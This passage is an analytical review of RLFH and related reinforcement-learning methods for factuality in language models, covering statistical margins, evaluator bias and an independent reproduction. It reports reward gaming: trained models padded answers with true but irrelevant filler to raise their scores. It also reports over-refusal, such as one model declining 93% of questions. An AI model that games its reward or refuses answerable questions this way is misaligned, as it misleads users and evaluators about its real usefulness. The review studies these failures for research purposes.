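The test sets are small, and Wen and colleagues report neither error bars nor repeated runs. Assuming that the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and treating the answers before and after training as independent, the margin of error on an average gain is roughly ±0.04. The true margin is probably smaller, perhaps ±0.03, because each model answered the same questions before and after training. Llama's gain of 0.047 is outside this margin, and Qwen's gain of 0.030 is on its edge. Differences of 0.01 or less between judges mean very little.

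Even these margins may be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the standard formulas usually understate uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and two of the three test sets here have fewer than 200. The estimate also leaves out differences between training runs, which can be noticeable in reinforcement learning.

I would be surprised if the improvement in FactScore were due to chance, and the evidence for this is stronger than Wen and co-authors point out. Across the granularity and judge tests, they trained six models from Qwen and six from Llama, and all twelve had a higher average FactScore than the model they started from. The six in each family share one baseline measurement, so an unluckily low baseline would inflate all six gains, but it would have to be quite low to account for the larger ones.

 

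The evaluator is another reason to doubt the results. Wen and colleagues checked the evaluator, Qwen2.5-72B, against human labels that Min and colleagues had collected for biographies written by older systems. The correlations were 0.923, 0.909 and 0.737, with error rates between 0.041 and 0.098. If "error rate" means the same thing as in the original study, the evaluator's FactScores were off by four to ten points, which is about as large as RLFH's average gains, or larger.

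The evaluator's error cancels out in a comparison of the same model before and after training, unless the error changes with the style of the answers. In Min and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages overrated InstructGPT's biographies by 5.1 points and those of the search-based PerplexityAI by only 0.8. RLFH changes how long and how cautious a model's answers are, so the evaluator's error may change too. Nobody has published human labels for RLFH models' answers that would show by how much.

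Qwen2.5-72B also belongs to the same family as one of the two trained models and might share its blind spots. This can't be the main reason for the gains, because Llama, which comes from another company, improved more. An independent replication would help with all these doubts, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which retrained five methods on the same Llama model, did not include RLFH.

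## How does RLFH compare with other ways of training models to be truthful?

RLFH is one of many methods that reward a language model for factual accuracy. These methods differ mainly in what they use to judge truth, how much text each reward covers, and whether training is on-policy. A method can check every fact in an answer and still give the whole answer a single score. RLFH combines Wikipedia checks, statement-level rewards and on-policy training, most of which already existed in 2023.

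### The forerunners

Rewards for parts of an answer go back to Fine-Grained RLHF, which Zeqiu Wu and colleagues published in 2023. People marked the errors in long answers, and the researchers trained separate reward models to detect irrelevant, false and incomplete content. PPO then applied most of these scores to individual phrases or sentences. Training was on-policy but depended on human labels.

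Katherine Tian and colleagues did without the labels later that year with factuality tuning. They had a model write several answers to each prompt, ranked the answers by FactScore, and trained the model on pairs of them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. The pairs stay fixed during training, so they stop reflecting what the model currently writes, a problem Wen and colleagues object to. The FACT-DPO and FACT-SFT baselines in the RLFH experiments are based on this method.

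Two projects from early 2024 used variations of this method. In Self-Alignment for Factuality, Xiaoying Zhang and colleagues had the model rate the truth of its own answers without consulting documents. In FLAME, Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues ranked answers to fact-seeking requests by accuracy and answers to other requests by how well they followed the instruction.

FactAlign, by Chao-Wei Huang and Yun-Nung Chen, appeared in October 2024, between the two versions of RLFH. It trains on a label for each sentence as well as on a judgment of the whole response, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* explains, so Wen and colleagues are not quite right to list it among methods that judge a response as a whole. FactAlign also collects new answers from the model between rounds. RLFH's advance over it is one of degree, since RLFH judges statements instead of sentences and collects new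 answers at every step.

RLFH combined the fine-grained rewards of Wu and colleagues with the automatic fact-checking of Tian and colleagues, and assigned rewards to individual statements. The 2025 version also had the model judge its own output.

Wen and colleagues never used the same reward to train on both stored answers and answers the model generated during training, so it is unclear how much on-policy training contributes. Their closest comparison is between FACT-DPO, which learns from stored answers, and the variant of RLFH that gave each whole answer one reward. On Llama, FACT-DPO averaged 0.645 and the RLFH variant averaged 0.647.

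### Credit for abstaining

RLFH gives a refusal a reward of zero, and the policy learns through training when refusing scores better than answering. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also gives refusals zero, but it scores each answer as a whole instead of splitting it into atomic statements. A right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. It trains the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average, so it needs no critic. In a group of wrong answers and refusals, the refusals score above average and become more likely. When a group contains enough right answers, refusals score below average and become less likely.

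Wei and colleagues tested both of RLFH's base models on HotpotQA without letting them look anything up. Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.9% to 18.9% of the questions, while its right answers barely changed, from 34.0% to 33.2%. The share it declined rose from about 12% to 48%. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 60.7% to 12.7% and its right answers from 24.6% to 22.5%, while the share it declined rose from about 15% to 65%. Users would find a model that declines this often frustrating, but both models lost few correct answers. The Llama model trained with RLFH, by contrast, answered every HotpotQA question.

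FactScore can hide wrong answers of this kind. In the RLFH tests, about two-thirds of the statements in untrained Llama's HotpotQA answers were correct. Here the same model answered only a third of the questions correctly, although the prompts and question samples differ.

When a refusal earns zero, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right exceeds 50%. Wei and colleagues also tried refusal rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, which move this break-even point to 25% and 75%. On CRAG, the question set they trained on, Llama declined 15.4% of questions with a reward of −0.5, 24.0% with zero and 33.7% with +0.5. Wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. The break-even point therefore affects how a model behaves, and those implied by RLFH's reward tables probably matter too, though Qwen's greater reticence shows that they are not the only influence.

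A side experiment by Wei and colleagues supports Wen and co-authors' criticism of probing a model's knowledge in advance. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, labeled a question unknown if none was right, and rewarded the model for refusing to answer those questions. The model's score, right answers minus wrong ones, dropped from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the fixed labels, which don't update as the model's knowledge changes during training.

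*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies fact-checking to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into atomic facts and checks them against Wikipedia. The reward adds the share of supported facts (0 to 1) to a score for the final answer: +2 if right, +1 for a refusal and −1 if wrong. On the answer score alone, a refusal earns more on average than an answer with less than a two-thirds chance of being right.

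On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave wrong answers to 78.0% of questions before this training and 57.7% after. Refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Correct answers stayed at about 1.7%, or five of the 300 questions, so the whole improvement came from refusing to answer more often.

The fact-checking, the part closest to RLFH, contributed little to this. Without it, 60.7% of answers were wrong. With fact-checking but no score for the final answer, 80.7% were wrong, compared with 74.0% for a model that Ren and colleagues rewarded only for using the right format. They also ran TruthRL, which doesn't check reasoning. Of the two models tested, one gave fewer wrong SimpleQA answers with TruthRL and the other with Ren and colleagues' method.

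This is evidence against checking facts in the reasoning, but weaker evidence against RLFH, because Ren and colleagues average the verdicts into one number per response, so the reward does not show which fact was wrong. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a method closer to RLFH, which scores the final answer and also scores each sentence of the reasoning against the evidence.

### Precision, detail and relevance

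The later method most like RLFH in purpose comes from Xilun Chen and colleagues at Meta and the University of Washington, in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They also train Llama 3.1 8B on its own fact-filled answers, and also try to stop it from earning its reward by saying little. For an answer with T claims, of which evidence supports F, the reward is

F ÷ (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · R

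where R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one by the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The logarithm resembles the one in RLFH's informativeness reward, but it counts only supported claims. To judge relevance, Chen and colleagues compare whole answers, whereas RLFH rates each statement.

They trained a model with each of several combinations. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the untrained model's.

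| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Rewarding precision and detail together produced the most accurate and most detailed answers, but GPT-4o rated them lowest. The model had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early model described him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore rewarded only precision and relevance in their main model.

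Their setup also used far more hardware. It ran a 70-billion-parameter judge on 32 H100 processors and used 40 more for training, while the 2025 version of RLFH used 16 processors in total.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, come closer than RLFH to basing the reward on what a model knows. Before training, they have the base model answer each question eight times. They then extract the claims from those answers, check them against Wikipedia, and keep the supported ones as a checklist. The checklist makes it possible to penalize the model for later leaving out a fact it had stated, whereas RLFH cannot penalize missing facts. Such an omission is much like what Wen and colleagues call evasive ignorance. A small reward model, trained on supported and refuted claims, scores what the checklist doesn't cover, so training needs no searches. Scoring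 took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for a reward based on FactScore.

The method raised the FactScore of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B from 61.1% to 65.0%, a gain about the size of RLFH's. Coverage improved more. On LongFact, a set of requests for long answers, recall (the number of supported claims divided by a target of 64) rose from 0.412 to 0.686, and precision rose slightly, from 0.788 to 0.808.

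Li and colleagues also trained the base model with the truthfulness score alone. Its precision on another test rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but its recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. RLFH's informativeness rating is meant to keep the model from becoming too cautious in this way.

The table sets these methods side by side.

| Method | Source of the verdict | What receives a reward or label | Training answers |
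|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Grained RLHF | People, through reward models | Phrase, sentence or answer | On-policy |
| Factuality tuning | Mainly Wikipedia | Whole answer | Collected beforehand |
| Self-Alignment for Factuality | The model's own judgment | Whole answer | Collected beforehand |
| FLAME | Retrieved documents | Whole answer | Collected beforehand |
| FactAlign | Retrieved documents | Sentence and answer | Collected in rounds |
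| RLFH | Wikipedia, read by the policy | Single statement | On-policy |
| TruthRL | Known answers | Whole answer | On-policy |
| KnowRL | Known answers and Wikipedia | Whole response | On-policy |
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Web search | Whole answer | On-policy |
| Li and colleagues | Claims checked before training | Whole answer | On-policy |

On-policy training has become common since RLFH, but statement-level rewards have not. Li and colleagues even name sentence-level rewards as future work.

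*Features as Rewards* (2026) derives the reward from the model's internal activity. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on that activity, estimates how strongly the model believes a claim, and this estimate becomes the reward. This fits the RLFH paper's definition of hallucination better than RLFH does, since it measures agreement with the model's beliefs rather than with an encyclopedia. It should also take less computation than running a judge. However, a model that firmly believes Turing was born in 1911 could earn a full reward for writing it. Training might also change the internal activity so that the probe's estimates are no longer accurate.

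### Five methods retrained

All the results so far come from the methods' own developers, except for the TruthRL runs by Ren and colleagues. In October 2026 Pratuat Amatya and three co-authors published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the first independent reproduction of five such methods. They chose FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, the method of Chen and colleagues (which they call FactGRPO), and FAITH, which estimates whether the model knows an answer and writes the estimate into the prompt. They first rebuilt each method in its original setting.

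| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography FactScore against standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in combined precision and recall | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, SimpleQA accuracy when answering | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
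| FAITH, precision | +1.2 | +0.3 |

None of the results reproduced in full. FactAlign's released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points, but a smaller model that Amatya and colleagues trained without part of the original data got worse. KnowRL's gain reproduced only in a narrow sense, because the released model refused 93.0% of 500 questions, up from 10.2%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

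They then trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of RLFH's own base models, and compared them on two sets of short questions and two sets of requests for long answers. No method gave a substantial improvement over the untrained model. Two differences in the models' favor were statistically significant, both on biographies and only after a filter had removed irrelevant claims:

- FAITH's precision rose from 0.283 to 0.372, but its "biographies" were about three words long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average.
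- FactGRPO's F1 score, which combines precision with recall, rose from 0.325 to 0.342. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 20. With a target of 23 the gain is no longer significant.

Amatya and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the rewards. For each method that answers at length, they found true but irrelevant claims, which they call filler, in about two-fifths of the biographies. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality, out of a maximum just under 1. This model was trained without the reward's relevance term, but adding it made no measurable difference because it is worth at most 0.1.

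The choice of evidence affected the scores more than the choice of method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140. The ranking also changed, and FactGRPO was now significantly better than the untrained model.

They also found that on-policy methods did no better than methods that learn from stored answers, but other evidence favors on-policy training. Chen and colleagues trained models both ways with precision as the only goal, and the on-policy model had slightly higher precision (69.7% against 67.8%), more supported claims and a better win rate. Li and colleagues also trained models both ways, using their own rewards. The FactScores were similar, but the on-policy model had far higher recall on LongFact (0.668 against 0.432). Stored answers become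 outdated only as the model changes, so short training runs like those in the reproduction may not show the difference.

### What this implies for RLFH

Amatya and colleagues did not test RLFH, and their results do not show how the five methods perform at full strength. They trained small adapters, which leave the original weights fixed, and ran each method once on the common benchmark. They trained FactGRPO for about a tenth of its published number of steps. They also found that the supervised stage before reinforcement learning set the length and format of the answers, which changed little afterwards. The published RLFH procedure has no such stage.

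Still, RLFH's developers measured its gains of three to five points themselves, on small tests, and published gains of this kind have not held up well. An independent test would probably find a smaller effect.

RLFH has some protection against filler, since a general remark about garden design should get the lowest informativeness rating and little or no reward. But it does reward supplementary facts, so the protection depends on how well a small model can tell them from useless ones.

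The possibility of filler also casts some doubt on RLFH's best result, the HotpotQA test on which Llama gave more correct facts and fewer false ones. The model that did worst in Chen and colleagues' preference test improved in the same way. Wen and colleagues describe their counts as "correct and relevant facts", but FactScore counts supported claims whether or not they are relevant. They checked whether answers had become more informative for Qwen, but not for Llama, the model whose answers grew. A preference test like Chen and colleagues' would show whether the extra facts were useful.

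The finding about evidence also matters for RLFH, which uses Wikipedia for both training and evaluation. A policy could raise its score partly by learning which kinds of facts Wikipedia contains. Some of the gain might then disappear if the evaluation used web search instead, because many of the statements discouraged in training would count as true.

Later researchers have paid RLFH little attention. Ren and colleagues cite the 2025 version in a long list of work on hallucination, but they do not test RLFH or include it in their comparisons. Nor do Wei and colleagues, Li and colleagues, or Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues present their method as the first on-policy recipe for factuality in long answers, although RLFH had trained on multi-sentence answers in much the same way fourteen months earlier.
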